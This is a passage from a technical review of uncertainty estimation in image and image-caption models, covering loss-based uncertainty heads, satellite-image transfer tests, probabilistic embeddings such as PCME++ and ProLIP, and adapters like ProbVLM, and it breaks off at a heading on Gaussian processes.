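Kirchhof and colleagues claim that their score captures aleatoric uncertainty without epistemic uncertainty. This is surprising, because a model's loss depends on both. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, write the expected classification loss as

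$$\mathbb{E}[\ell] = H(p^*) + \mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p)$$

where $p^*$ is the true distribution of labels for the image and $p$ is the classifier's prediction. The entropy $H(p^*)$ is the aleatoric part, which even a perfect classifier would have. The KL divergence is the epistemic part, the extra loss from predicting $p$ instead of $p^*$. Three cases show how they combine:

| Photograph | Prediction | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part | Expected loss |
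|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred, equally likely to be a seal or a penguin | 50% seal, 50% penguin | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| The same photograph | 90% seal, 10% penguin | 0.69 | 0.51 | 1.20 |
| Sharp photograph of an okapi | 30% okapi | 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

A perfect loss predictor would give the last two cases the same score. Lahlou and colleagues estimate epistemic uncertainty by predicting the loss and subtracting a separate estimate of the aleatoric part. When they have no aleatoric estimate, they use the whole predicted loss as a cautious upper bound on the epistemic part.

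The 2024 head might still miss most of the epistemic part, plausibly because it learned from the classifier's losses on ImageNet-21k, the same collection on which the classifier had trained. A classifier has usually fitted its training images well, so its remaining losses there come mostly from ambiguous pictures and inconsistent labels. Lahlou and colleagues warn that a predictor trained on such losses generally underestimates epistemic uncertainty, and recommend using images the main model has not seen. The head in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation* also learns from demonstrations that the robot controller had trained on, but some of its training examples contain deliberately misleading context, so it also learns from situations where the controller is likely to fail.

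If this explanation is right, the head was simply trained on few examples of one kind of uncertainty and has not learned to separate the two.

### Three tests of the aleatoric claim

Kirchhof and colleagues give three pieces of evidence. First, ImageNet validation images that annotators had found ambiguous, giving them several labels or none, tended to get higher uncertainty scores than the others, with an AUROC of 0.701.

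However, many images with several labels contain several objects, and even a clear image of this kind can have a high classification loss because only one of its labels counts as correct. A score that agrees with annotators may also still reflect epistemic uncertainty. In the 2024 benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, almost every method agreed with annotators to a similar degree, including methods meant to measure epistemic uncertainty.

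The second piece of evidence is that damaging an image raises its score. On the birds, cars and products, scores rose steadily as Kirchhof and colleagues added more blur, noise or grey boxes, or zoomed in further. This damage removes information, but except for zooming, it also makes the images unfamiliar, because the head was not trained on these changes. Mucsányi and colleagues, including Kirchhof, used corrupted photographs in their benchmark to test epistemic uncertainty. Higher scores on corrupted images could therefore reflect lost information, unfamiliarity or both. A more informative test would make images unfamiliar without removing information, for example by turning them upside down, and check that the scores stay the same.

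The third argument compares scores on the pretraining images with scores on datasets the model had never seen. If the score contained epistemic uncertainty, it should be higher on the unseen datasets, but the AUROC for separating the two groups was 0.503, which is about chance.

This is the best evidence of the three, but it has other possible explanations. Product photographs usually show one object against a plain background, so they may be less ambiguous than ImageNet pictures. Lower aleatoric uncertainty could then cancel out higher epistemic uncertainty. The subjects of the unseen datasets were also fairly familiar, since ImageNet-21k contains many birds, cars and household objects.

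An uncertainty score that does not rise on unfamiliar images can also be dangerous. Suppose a search engine accepts the 80% of familiar images with the lowest scores, and 10% of these lead to errors. If the scores are distributed the same way in a new collection, the same threshold accepts 80% of the new images, even if half of those lead to errors. The sharp okapi photo would be accepted because nothing in it is blurred or hidden.

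Kirchhof and colleagues see the flat distribution as an advantage. They argue that every image in a new collection is unfamiliar, so high epistemic uncertainty everywhere would obscure the differences in ambiguity. But raising all the scores by the same amount would not change their order, and if unfamiliarity raised some scores more than others, a good estimate of it should help to predict errors.

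### The dispute over the distinction

The third test also assumes that aleatoric uncertainty stays the same on unfamiliar data. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) calls this widespread assumption misleading. A model can only estimate how ambiguous an input is, and an estimate from limited data can be badly wrong.

*Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025), which shares two authors with the 2024 method, makes a similar point. It cites work by Valdenegro-Toro and Mori, who found that aleatoric estimates are unreliable on unfamiliar data and that some models output the same variance for all of it. If scores look the same on familiar and unfamiliar images, the estimates may therefore have stopped responding to the ambiguity of the new images. The head's R-AUROC on most of the unseen datasets is evidence against a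 complete failure of this kind, but the result on house numbers is consistent with one.

The 2025 article also shows that researchers define epistemic uncertainty in contradictory ways. Suppose a model has learned that a coin always lands on the same side, but not which side. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement between the remaining explanations, but close to zero if it means the number of remaining explanations, because only two are left.

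Aleatoric uncertainty has a similar problem, which matters for any head on a frozen encoder. Suppose a photograph shows a warbler clearly enough to identify its species, but the encoder drops the relevant detail. No classifier that reads only the embedding can recover the species, however much training data it has. The resulting error is aleatoric if aleatoric uncertainty is defined as what the best model of a given type cannot remove, but epistemic if it is defined as what the photograph itself leaves open. The claim that the score is purely aleatoric is easier to defend under the first definition.

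*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* proposes to start from a decision and its loss instead, and to define uncertainty as the lowest expected loss that any decision can achieve under the model's predictions. How much of this uncertainty can be reduced then depends on the learning method and on which new data would be collected. The paper adds that a model's own uncertainty is not a reliable sign of whether to trust the model, so the model must still be tested against outside data.

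*JUCAL* (2026), a method for calibrating aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty together, still distinguishes the two. It defines aleatoric uncertainty as what remains for someone who knows the exact distribution of labels for each input, and notes that measuring additional features can reduce it.

In practice, two separate uncertainty scores may be better than one score for every purpose. Mucsányi and colleagues found that formulas for splitting a model's uncertainty into two parts did not work, but they had more success with two unrelated methods: class entropy and the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an embedding lies from those of the training classes. The Mahalanobis method was the best at detecting corrupted images. Its scores did not correlate with annotator disagreement, and their rank correlation with class entropy was only 0.15. But they had fitted the method to corruptions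 of the same severity as those in the test, and it lost its lead when the corruptions were one level stronger.

*Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues, 2026) adds an estimate of epistemic uncertainty to a frozen network without changing its predictions. The method stores activations from the training data and uses them to compute a variance for the activations of each new input. Combined with a predicted loss, such a variance might flag a sharp image of an unfamiliar animal, such as an okapi.

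### Satellite and aerial images

Kondylatos and colleagues put the 2024 method to a harder test in 2025. They compared the released ImageNet heads with heads they had trained on images of the Earth's surface. For the latter, they first trained classifiers on satellite or aerial images, then froze the encoders and trained heads with the same ranking loss. They used four sizes of Vision Transformer, and only the visible colours in the main comparison. Six datasets served for testing, and two of them also for training:

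| Dataset | Task | Ground covered by one pixel | Region | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigEarthNet | 19 types of land cover | 10 m | Europe | Training and testing |
| Flair | 19 types of land cover | 20 cm | France | Training and testing |
| MLRSNet | 60 scene classes | 10 cm to 10 m | Worldwide | Testing |
| Woody | Tree species | 50 cm | Chile | Testing |
| Waititu | Invasive tree species | 50 cm | New Zealand | Testing |
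| MARIDA | Floating debris | 10 m | Worldwide | Testing |

The heads trained on Earth images predicted retrieval errors better than chance on nearly all datasets and measures. The ImageNet heads did worse than chance, so images with higher uncertainty scores tended to have better neighbours. The failure must lie in the heads, because the ImageNet encoders' embeddings retrieved similar images about as well as the others did. Kondylatos and colleagues explain that a head learns to predict the loss of one particular task, and recognising objects such as cats is too different from recognising land cover. Perhaps an ImageNet head assigns high uncertainty to a uniform field because the image contains no object, even though it is among the easiest to match with another field.

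Cloudy images provide a direct test of the claim that the pretrained uncertainties are aleatoric. BigEarthNet sets aside images with extensive cloud, cloud shadow or snow. Heads trained on Flair gave these images higher uncertainty scores than the clean ones for all four encoder sizes, but heads trained on ImageNet did not. A cloud that hides the ground removes information, so a general measure of aleatoric uncertainty should have risen. The ImageNet heads seem to have learned only which photographs are hard to assign to ImageNet classes.

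### Transfer between regions, tasks and resolutions

The uncertainty scores transferred well among images of the Earth. Heads trained on French aerial images gave the best results on the forests of Chile and New Zealand. Heads trained on images of land worked about as well on floating debris at sea as on other land datasets. Detailed class labels were unnecessary. When Kondylatos and colleagues merged BigEarthNet's 19 classes into five broad ones, such as forest and sea, the two smaller models mostly improved and the two larger ones did about as well as before.

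Larger encoders had better embeddings but not better scores. The following results are for heads trained and tested on BigEarthNet. An image's nearest neighbour counts as right if it contains all of the image's classes, and a score of 0.5 is chance:

| Encoder size | Right neighbours | Quality of the uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 52.6% | 0.657 |
| Small | 59.2% | 0.646 |
| Base | 66.4% | 0.616 |
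| Large | 71.6% | 0.607 |

This does not necessarily mean that the larger models' heads are worse, because each head has to predict the errors of its own encoder, and the errors that a better encoder still makes may be harder to predict. Heads for radar images showed much the same pattern, with values between 0.641 and 0.665.

Image resolution mattered more than region or subject. Kondylatos and colleagues trained large models on BigEarthNet images 120, 60, 30 and 16 pixels across. The 120-pixel images gave the best scores on the four datasets with finer detail. For BigEarthNet and the debris images, 60 or 30 pixels were enough, and 16 pixels made nearly all results worse.

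They then shrank the Flair test images step by step. Heads trained on sharper images did better up to a factor of eight, and heads trained on coarser images did better beyond that. Kondylatos and colleagues conclude that the ground covered by one pixel should be similar in training and use. Their results could also be explained by the number of pixels per image, which may matter more. Even after shrinking by a factor of 32, a Flair pixel covers 6.4 metres, which is finer than the 10 metres of the sharpest BigEarthNet images. But Flair images are 512 pixels across, so shrinking them by factors of 8, 16 and 32 leaves 64, 32 and 16 pixels, close to the sizes of the coarser training images.

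### Where one score per image was too little

Kondylatos and colleagues also tested whether the scores predict the errors of other models. For each dataset, they trained a separate model on the task itself, such as marking tree species, and then gradually removed the images with the highest uncertainty scores. If the scores predict errors, the model's average loss on the remaining images should fall. It generally did when the scores came from heads trained on Earth images, even though those heads had learned from a different encoder and a different task.

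Flair was the exception. All the heads trained on Earth images failed there, including those trained on Flair itself, and the ImageNet heads did best. Kondylatos and colleagues suspected that averaging the loss over all pixels hid small areas with large errors. When they instead used the loss of the worst pixel in each image, the heads trained on Earth images gave nearly ideal results and the ImageNet heads failed. Their explanation is plausible, since a small patch of an unusual surface can make an otherwise simple image difficult, but they chose this measure after seeing the first result, so it would need to be confirmed on other data.

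A single score per image doesn't show which parts of the image are uncertain. Vision Transformers also compute a vector for each patch of an image, here 16 by 16 pixels, so Kondylatos and colleagues applied the trained head to each patch separately. The resulting maps showed high uncertainty over snow and clouds, as one would hope, but they did not always match the locations of the errors, because the head had learned only to score whole images.

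## From PCME to ProLIP: images and captions that match in many ways

Most uncertainty methods for images deal with photographs in which something is blurred, hidden or cut off. Captions add a difficulty that a better photograph would not remove. For a sharp picture of a train at a station, "a train", "a train station" and "people waiting to board a train" are all correct captions. The caption "a photo" also fits almost every image.

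*Multiplicity is an Inevitable and Inherent Challenge in Multimodal Learning* (Chun and Russakovsky, 2025) uses the term multiplicity for cases where an image has more than one valid caption or a caption has more than one valid image. One reason this happens is that a camera records everything in view, while a caption writer picks out a few things. Whether a caption matches an image also depends on the task, which could be to name the main object, describe the whole scene or guess what happens next.

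### Correct matches that nobody marked

Image-caption datasets record only a few of the valid image-caption pairs. COCO Caption, a standard dataset, has 123,287 photographs with five captions each, and training treats every other combination as wrong. In 2022, ECCV Caption had people check more combinations in the test set. *Improved Probabilistic Image-Text Representations* (Chun, 2023) reports that 88.2% of the correct images for a caption and 72.1% of the correct captions for an image were marked as wrong. On average, a caption fits about 8.5 images, but only one of them is marked as correct.

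Suppose five photographs show much the same scene, and each of their five captions fits all of them. Each photograph has only one marked caption, so only 5 of the 25 possible pairs are marked as matches. For any one photograph, the InfoNCE loss is lowest when the marked caption gets a probability of 1, so training pushes the other four captions away. Chun and Russakovsky argue that an ideal loss would give each caption a probability of 1/5.

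Their calculation covers one photograph at a time. Across all five photographs, each caption is marked as the match equally often, so an encoder that gives the photographs the same embedding still does best by assigning each caption a probability of 1/5. The harm comes when an encoder can tell the photographs apart and memorises which caption belongs to which photograph. Larger encoders should be more prone to this.

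Hardest negative mining makes the problem worse. This common technique uses only the most similar unmarked caption as the negative example, and that caption is often correct.

Missing matches also distort the scores. On COCO, Recall@1 is the share of queries for which the top result is a marked partner, so a search that returns a correct but unmarked image counts as a failure. A better measure is mAP@R. For a query with $R$ correct items, it adds up the precision at the position of each correct item in the first $R$ results, then divides by $R$.

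Suppose nine images fit a caption. A list of nine results in which only the first is wrong has a Recall@1 of 0 and an mAP@R of 68.6%, while a list in which only the first is right has a Recall@1 of 100% and an mAP@R of 11.1%. *Position*, a set of slides by Chun and Russakovsky on the same argument, gives preference scores of 70.9 and 10.7, respectively, for lists with these values.

The choice of measure changes how models rank. In Chun's results, averaged over both search directions, BLIP has a Recall@1 of 73.1% and the older model VSRN has 46.7%, but VSRN has the higher mAP@R on ECCV Caption, at 42.3% against 40.5%. The new annotations are also incomplete. People checked up to 25 candidates per query, retrieved by five models, so a model gets no credit for a correct match that all five missed.

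### Replacing samples with a formula

PCME (probabilistic cross-modal embeddings, 2021) applied the sampled match probability of hedged instance embeddings to image-caption pairs. One encoder outputs a Gaussian for the image and another outputs a Gaussian for the caption. Each comparison draws eight random points from each Gaussian and computes 64 distances, which fast search indexes built for single vectors cannot do.

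Chun's successor, PCME++, uses the expected squared distance between the two distributions, which has an exact formula:

$$d(Z_v, Z_t) = \mathbb{E}\|Z_v - Z_t\|^2 = \|\mu_v - \mu_t\|^2 + s_v + s_t$$

Here $\mu_v$ and $\mu_t$ are the means for the image and the caption, and $s_v$ and $s_t$ are their variances summed over all coordinates. The formula follows because the difference between two independent random vectors has mean $\mu_v - \mu_t$ and variances equal to the sums of theirs. The match probability is $\operatorname{sigmoid}(-a\,d + b)$, with learned constants $a$ and $b$. Training PCME took 33% longer than training PCME++ on the same hardware.

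Suppose an image and a caption have the same mean, and $a = b = 5$, the values at which training starts. If the pair is marked as a match one time in five, the loss is lowest when the predicted match probability is 0.2, which requires $d = 1.28$. The means contribute nothing to $d$, so the variances must add up to 1.28. If the pair is always marked as a match, the loss keeps falling as $d$ shrinks, so the variances go to zero. Vague items therefore end up with larger variances than specific ones.

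The Wasserstein distance, a common measure of how far apart two distributions are, doesn't have this effect. For these Gaussians, its square is $\|\mu_v - \mu_t\|^2 + \|\sigma_v - \sigma_t\|^2$, where $\sigma$ is the vector of standard deviations. Only the difference between the widths counts. With one coordinate and equal means, the two measures are:

| Standard deviations | Expected squared distance | Squared Wasserstein distance |
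|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.1 and 1 | 1.01 | 0.81 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 |

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions can be zero at any width, as long as both widths are equal, so minimizing it does not make the distributions narrow even when the match is certain.

Chun demonstrated the difference with 1,500 points in two dimensions, divided into three classes. 450 of the points were confusing and randomly counted as one of two classes. Training adjusted each point's mean and variance directly, without an encoder. With the expected squared distance, the average variance was 3.05 for confusing points and 1.68 for the others. With the Wasserstein distance, the averages were 2.80 and 2.69, so the variance hardly distinguished the two groups.

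On COCO, a model trained with the Wasserstein distance reached an mAP@R of only 1.9%, compared with 39.3% for the expected squared distance. Something must have gone wrong in the optimisation, because poor uncertainty estimates cannot explain this result. If all widths are equal, the Wasserstein distance is just the distance between the means, and training on that distance alone works well.

### What the formula leaves out

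The expected squared distance depends on a distribution only through its mean and total variance. If every image gets the vector $(\mu_v, \sqrt{s_v}, 0)$ and every caption the vector $(\mu_t, 0, \sqrt{s_t})$, the squared distance between them is exactly $d$. Point embeddings with two more coordinates can therefore represent any pattern of matches that PCME++ can. But PCME++ puts the uncertainty in a known place, where a downstream module can read it.

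The formula also uses only the distribution's mean and variance, not its shape. Suppose the half-hidden number could read 17 or 47, and 17, 27, 37 and 47 again sit at positions 0 to 3 on a line. A distribution with two tight peaks at 0 and 3 has mean 1.5 and variance 2.25. Its expected squared distance is 4.5 to a clear 17 or 47 but only 2.5 to a clear 27 or 37, so the two impossible readings rank first. The sampled match probability of hedged instance embeddings ranked the readings correctly for the same distribution.

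Chun, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Language-Image Pre-Training*, argue that mixtures of Gaussians are unnecessary because a single Gaussian with more dimensions can give the same distances. That is true, but only because this distance does not account for separate peaks in a distribution.

Training can also lower the match probability of an image and a caption by moving their means apart instead of increasing their variances. The means had little room to move in the two-dimensional example, but the COCO embeddings have 1,024 dimensions. PCME++ therefore keeps the KL term from hedged instance embeddings. When Chun removed the term, the average uncertainty on COCO fell from 7.1 to 0.0002. The argument that vague items get large variances thus depends partly on the KL term.

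### Results on COCO

PCME++ also handles unmarked matches in two other ways. If an unmarked caption is at least as close to an image as the marked one, a second loss term with a weight of 0.1 treats it as correct. The method also blends some training images and gives the blends partial match labels.

Chun trained several methods on COCO, starting from CLIP's weights. The following mAP@R values on ECCV Caption are for three sizes of image encoder. VSE∞ is a point method with hardest negative mining, and the last column shows PCME++ without variances:

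| Image encoder | VSE∞ | InfoNCE | PCME | PCME++ | PCME++, means only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 40.0% | 39.0% | 39.1% | 40.1% | 39.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 41.7% | 41.1% | 41.0% | 42.1% | 41.2% |
| ViT-L/14 | 20.2% | 35.6% | 41.2% | 42.1% | not reported |

With the two smaller encoders, the variances add 0.6 and 0.9 points. With the largest encoder (last row), both point methods get much worse, but neither probabilistic method does. Chun and Russakovsky cite this as evidence that training that assumes one correct partner can fail as models grow.

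This result fits the idea that large encoders memorise the marked pairs, but it doesn't show that variances prevent it. PCME and PCME++ also use a different loss, which is computed for each pair separately. Testing a means-only version with ViT-L/14 would have shown whether the variances or the loss were responsible. All methods used training settings chosen for VSE∞ with the smallest encoder, which may not suit the largest one.

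Tests with deliberately wrong labels support the same conclusion. When Chun shuffled half the training pairs, mAP@R with ViT-B/32 was 18.0% for VSE∞, 33.6% for InfoNCE and 35.7% for PCME++. InfoNCE also uses point embeddings, so most of the damage to VSE∞ seems to come from hardest negative mining.

### ProLIP's uncertainty token and pairwise loss

PCME++ did not scale well to general-purpose training. On a larger web collection, it needed CLIP's ordinary loss in addition to its own, and its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was only about 34%. To classify an image zero-shot, the model compares it with captions made from each class name, such as "a photo of a cat", and chooses the class whose captions match best.

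ProLIP (probabilistic language-image pre-training), by Chun and colleagues, was the first probabilistic model of this kind trained on a billion-scale dataset. Its training data, DataComp-1B, contained about 1.12 billion usable captioned images from the web.

ProLIP's image encoder is a Vision Transformer, which represents each patch of an image as a vector called a token. Such encoders commonly add a class token, whose output serves as the embedding. ProLIP also adds an uncertainty token. Both tokens pass through the same layers as the patches and can draw on information from all of them. The class token's output, scaled to length one, becomes the mean, and the uncertainty token's output becomes the logarithm of the variance in each of 768 coordinates. The text encoder works the same way, with both tokens at the end of the caption.

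This adds at most 0.6 million parameters to the encoders that Chun and colleagues compared, whereas the separate uncertainty block in PCME++ adds 20 to 40 million. The variances start very small, at about 0.00005 per coordinate, which makes training more stable.

The main loss uses the same distance as PCME++. For means of length one, $\|\mu_v - \mu_t\|^2 = 2 - 2\mu_v \cdot \mu_t$, so $1 - d/2$ equals the cosine similarity minus half of the total variance. The loss for one image and one caption is

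$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \operatorname{sigmoid}\Big(y\,\Big[a\Big(\mu_v \cdot \mu_t - \frac{s_v + s_t}{2}\Big) + b\Big]\Big)$$

with $y = 1$ for a marked pair and $y = -1$ for any other. Training adds up this loss over all combinations in a batch of 16,384 images and captions. In InfoNCE, several correct captions have to share a total probability of one, but here each pair has its own probability, so several captions can match an image at once.

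In a small test with the uncertainty token, the PCME++ loss alone reached 0.1% ImageNet accuracy, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. The ProLIP loss reached 37.4%. Chun and colleagues attribute the difference to rounding errors in squared distances and to gradients that vanish quickly with the PCME++ loss. Mathematically, the two losses are the same function of the means and variances, up to a change in the learned constants, so the improvement must come from how the computer evaluates and scales the loss, or from its starting values.

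### The inclusion loss

The pairwise loss sometimes produced counterintuitive variances. A caption such as "photo" should have a distribution wide enough to cover all photographs, but it did not always have one. Chun and colleagues therefore added a loss that encourages one distribution to include another.

It starts from the integral $\int p_1(x)^2\, p_2(x)\,dx$ for two densities $p_1$ and $p_2$. Squaring $p_1$ emphasises the places where it is high, so the integral is large if $p_2$ is also high there. The inclusion score compares this integral with its counterpart in the other direction:

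$$H(Z_1 \subset Z_2) = \log \int p_1^2\, p_2\,dx - \log \int p_1\, p_2^2\,dx$$

A positive score is supposed to mean that $Z_2$ includes $Z_1$. The loss is $-\log\operatorname{sigmoid}(cH)$ with a fixed constant $c$, so training raises $H$. ProLIP applies it in two ways:

- The distribution of a caption should include that of its image, because a caption usually leaves out details.
- The distribution of a masked input should include that of the original. Training hides 75% of the tokens for one in eight image-caption pairs, by dropping image patches and replacing words with a mask symbol.

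For Gaussians with one coordinate, with $r = \sigma_2^2/\sigma_1^2$, the integrals give

$$H = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{r(r+2)}{2r+1} + (\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2\left[\frac{1}{2\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2} - \frac{1}{\sigma_1^2 + 2\sigma_2^2}\right]$$

Both terms are positive or zero if $Z_2$ is wider than $Z_1$, and negative or zero if it is narrower. The sign of the score therefore depends only on which distribution is wider, wherever the two lie. With standard deviations of 0.5 and 1, the score is 0.49 for equal means. It rises to 2.49 when the means are 3 apart, even though the distributions then hardly overlap and the wide one no longer covers the narrow one.

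Chun and colleagues reject a similar score based on KL divergences because swapping the two distributions only flips its sign, so even when two distributions are unrelated, one always appears to include the other. Their own score has the same property. The inclusion loss trains the model on which variances should be larger, and only the pairwise loss brings matching distributions together. For numerical stability, the training code also computes the score as if both distributions were much wider than they are, which makes their positions matter even less.

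The loss has a strong effect on the variances. In small-scale tests, the average total variances were:

| Inclusion loss | Images | Captions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.328 | 0.075 |
| Masked inputs only | 0.332 | 0.061 |
| Captions include images | 0.008 | 0.232 |
| Both | 0.009 | 0.225 |

ProLIP's captions are generally more uncertain than its images, but without the caption term, the images were more uncertain. The result therefore reflects the researchers' decision to include that term rather than a pattern learned from the data.

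### Comparison with point embeddings

With the ViT-B/16 encoder and 12.8 billion training examples, counting repeats, ProLIP has a zero-shot accuracy of 74.6% on ImageNet. Chun and colleagues give 73.5% for a CLIP model trained on the same number of examples. They also compared models trained on 1.28 billion examples from DataComp-1B, including SigLIP, a point-embedding model with a pairwise loss like ProLIP's:

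| Model | ImageNet | Image-caption retrieval | Average of 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 67.2% | 53.4% | 57.1% |
| SigLIP | 67.4% | 53.4% | 56.7% |
| ProLIP | 67.8% | 53.0% | 57.9% |

ProLIP is slightly better overall but slightly worse at retrieval, where it should matter most that an image or caption can have several valid matches. Most of the measures in the retrieval score accept only one match per query, so valid matches that aren't labeled count as errors and could hide part of any real gain.

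The overall lead is also uncertain. ProLIP's average ranged from 56.6% to 57.9% across seven settings of the inclusion loss, and the table shows the best one. The safest conclusion is that ProLIP provides variances with no visible loss of accuracy. Its predecessors had not done this at a comparable scale.

### Caption length and masking

Short captions tend to have larger variances. In a collection of three million web captions, the most uncertain was "film series". Chun and colleagues also used sets of four increasingly specific captions, for example from "water sports" to "kite surfer in the air on top of a red board". In 90.0% of neighbouring pairs, the more general caption had the larger variance.

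Some very long captions also had high variances, including automatically generated web text that repeats phrases about invoice templates. A high variance is reasonable for such a caption because it gives little information about its image despite its length.

Hiding parts of an image has a much weaker effect. Chun and colleagues cut objects out of COCO photographs and pasted them onto a blank background. According to the inclusion score, more than 70% of these reduced images included the original, but the average variance rose only from 0.014 to 0.015. When they covered the central 10% of ImageNet photographs, accuracy fell from 74.6% to 73.2% and the average variance rose only from 0.0148 to 0.0153. ProLIP was trained to give masked images larger variances, so even these small rises are partly a result of training.

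Deliberate attacks are a harder test because training with the inclusion loss did not prepare the model for them. Chun and colleagues added noise optimised to cause mistakes. After one optimisation step, accuracy on 1,000 photographs fell from 72.9% to 20.0%, but the average variance barely changed, rising from 0.0147 to 0.0149. After 40 steps, the average variance was 0.0190.

### Ambiguity or generality

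Even a sharp picture of a clock on a white background can have a high variance in ProLIP, because its caption could be a product name, a description of its design or just the word "clock". A crowded street scene can have a low variance because its captions tend to be more specific.

For captions, generality and ambiguity are largely the same thing. The words "a photo" could describe almost any scene, so the distribution over possible scenes should be broad. An image, however, can match many captions even when its content is unambiguous. It is clear what the clock picture shows, and the only uncertainty is what someone would write about it. ProLIP's image variance at least partly measures this uncertainty about the caption.

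Chun and colleagues acknowledge that which images should be more uncertain depends on the captions in the training data. Images with few objects should be more uncertain if captions list every object, but crowded images should be more uncertain if each caption describes a different object. Their web data contains both kinds of caption, though plain images tended to get higher variances.

Whether high image variance signals a likely misclassification depends on the dataset. On MNIST's handwritten digits, the correlation between variance and classification accuracy was −0.98, so images with higher variance were misclassified more often. On ImageNet it was +0.98. Plain product pictures have high variances and are easy to classify, while cluttered scenes have low variances and are hard. A system that rejected the highest-variance ImageNet photographs would therefore discard many of the easiest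 ones.

A similar caution applies to PCME++. On COCO, Recall@1 fell steadily as Chun's variances rose, but some of the errors the variances predicted are correct results that the dataset counts as wrong. If a caption fits twenty images and only one is marked as a match, even a perfect search will usually return an unmarked one first. The variance does capture how ambiguous the annotations are, which was Chun's aim.

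### Can better data remove the problem?

In a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Chun and Russakovsky argue that multiplicity is inherent in learning from several kinds of data, and that researchers should design datasets, training and tests around it.

Chun and Russakovsky argue that larger models and datasets are not enough. They agree that scaling will keep improving average scores, but they say it leaves the labels incomplete, which matters more as models approach the limit of a benchmark. There is strong evidence that incomplete labels affect scoring, since the corrected COCO annotations considerably change the ranking of existing models. The evidence that they affect training is weaker, because CLIP and SigLIP ignore multiplicity and still come within about a percentage point of ProLIP on the average of 38 tasks.

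They extend the argument to models that generate text. Training on one reference answer per question, they say, suppresses other valid answers. With enough data this need not happen, because if the reference answers are random draws from the valid ones, the usual loss is lowest when the model gives each answer its true probability. The problem arises when a model memorises particular answers or when one style dominates the references. Chun and Russakovsky suggest that one style may dominate when AI models write the captions, since these models often reduce many valid descriptions to one standard version.

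The other objection is that careful design can avoid multiplicity, for instance with longer captions that fit fewer images. Chun and Russakovsky reply that several long captions can still fit the same image, and that very specific training data may work less well for general tasks.

*LongProLIP* (Chun, 2025) shows this trade-off clearly. Chun extended ProLIP's limit from 64 to 256 text tokens (words or parts of words) and trained it further on 1.2 million images with detailed captions. For the version first trained on 1.28 billion examples, average Recall@1 on a test with long captions rose from 55.5% to 85.8%, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 67.8% to 3.7%. CLIP lost only 3.9 points with the same training. Chun suspects that this version of ProLIP had not learned its uncertainties well enough to keep them stable. The version trained on 12.8 billion examples lost about 5 points. Mixing in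 short captions prevented the loss but reduced the gain on long ones.

One alternative to probabilistic embeddings is to give each input a fixed number of vectors. These can represent distinct meanings better than a single broad distribution, but an image may have more meanings than vectors. Another is to treat unmarked matches as label noise, but this still gives each input one point, and Chun and Russakovsky report that it brought negligible benefits at large scale. A third is to filter out vague pairs before training, which has improved data quality and works with any encoder.

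Chun and Russakovsky acknowledge that the practical gains from probabilistic models "remain modest" and that their usefulness is still open to debate. Training one from scratch also takes a lot of compute. Even the smaller ViT-B/16 version of ProLIP took about a day on 32 high-end GPUs. This is one reason other researchers leave CLIP unchanged and add uncertainty estimates afterwards.

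## Adding uncertainty to a frozen vision-language model

Adding an uncertainty estimate to a trained model such as CLIP takes far less data and computing time than training a probabilistic model such as ProLIP. It also usually leaves the model's search results and class labels almost unchanged.

### The limits of a frozen vector

Most of these methods compute an uncertainty score $u(z)$ from the finished embedding $z$ alone, so two inputs with the same vector must get the same score, as with feature collapse. Suppose half of the images with a given vector are clear 27s with an uncertainty of 0, and the other half could be read as 17 or 47 and should have an uncertainty of 1. The score that minimizes squared error is 0.5, which is wrong for every image. Predicting a frozen encoder's loss from its embeddings has the same limit.

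A distribution centred on the frozen vector also keeps any error in where the encoder placed the input. If the encoder has placed an ambiguous number among the clear 27s, a wider Gaussian will reach the 17s and 47s, but its peak will stay among the 27s.

A method can do better if it uses the output of an earlier layer. CLIP's image encoder first computes a feature vector $\phi$, then multiplies it by a matrix $P$ and scales the result to length one. The last two steps can map different feature vectors to the same embedding. Of the methods described here, only the Bayesian one uses $\phi$.

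### ProbVLM: an adapter for each encoder

*ProbVLM* (Upadhyay, Karthik and colleagues, 2023) was the first to turn the embeddings of a large frozen vision-language model into distributions. It adds a three-layer network, called an adapter, to each encoder. For each coordinate of the embedding, the adapter outputs the centre $\hat z$, scale $\alpha$ and shape $\beta$ of a generalised Gaussian, whose density is proportional to $\exp(-(|z-\hat z|/\alpha)^\beta)$. At $\beta = 2$ this is an ordinary Gaussian, and smaller values of $\beta$ give heavier tails.

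The adapters learn from image-caption pairs, such as those in COCO, using two losses. The first is low when the predicted distribution gives high probability to the vector the adapter received. The second is low when an image's distribution gives high probability to its caption's vector, and the caption's distribution to the image's vector.

Only the second loss has much to do with ambiguity. As in probabilistic face embeddings, each loss pushes the variance towards the average squared distance between the centre and its target. In the first loss this distance is the adapter's copying error. In the second it is the distance to the partner, which is large when similar images have widely scattered captions. Upadhyay and colleagues confirmed that the scores become meaningful only when the second loss has some weight.

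However, part of the distance between an image and its caption is the same for every pair. CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the sphere, so even a perfectly specific caption lies some way from its image.

To estimate epistemic uncertainty, ProbVLM runs the adapter several times with random parts switched off and measures how much $\hat z$ varies. This variation reflects uncertainty about the adapter's weights rather than CLIP's.

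To test the scores, Upadhyay and colleagues grouped queries by uncertainty level and computed Recall@1 for each level. They report how well a straight line fits the decline in recall, and the rank correlation between level and recall, which should ideally be −1. With CLIP and adapters trained on COCO, the rank correlation on COCO was −0.99 when using images to retrieve captions, but only −0.30 when using captions to retrieve images. On three other datasets it ranged from −0.60 to −0.99.

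An almost useless score can pass this test. If recall fell in even steps from 51% at the most certain level to 49% at the least certain, both measures would be perfect. With only five levels, a random score would also reach −0.8 or lower about 7% of the time.

### GroVE: Gaussian processes

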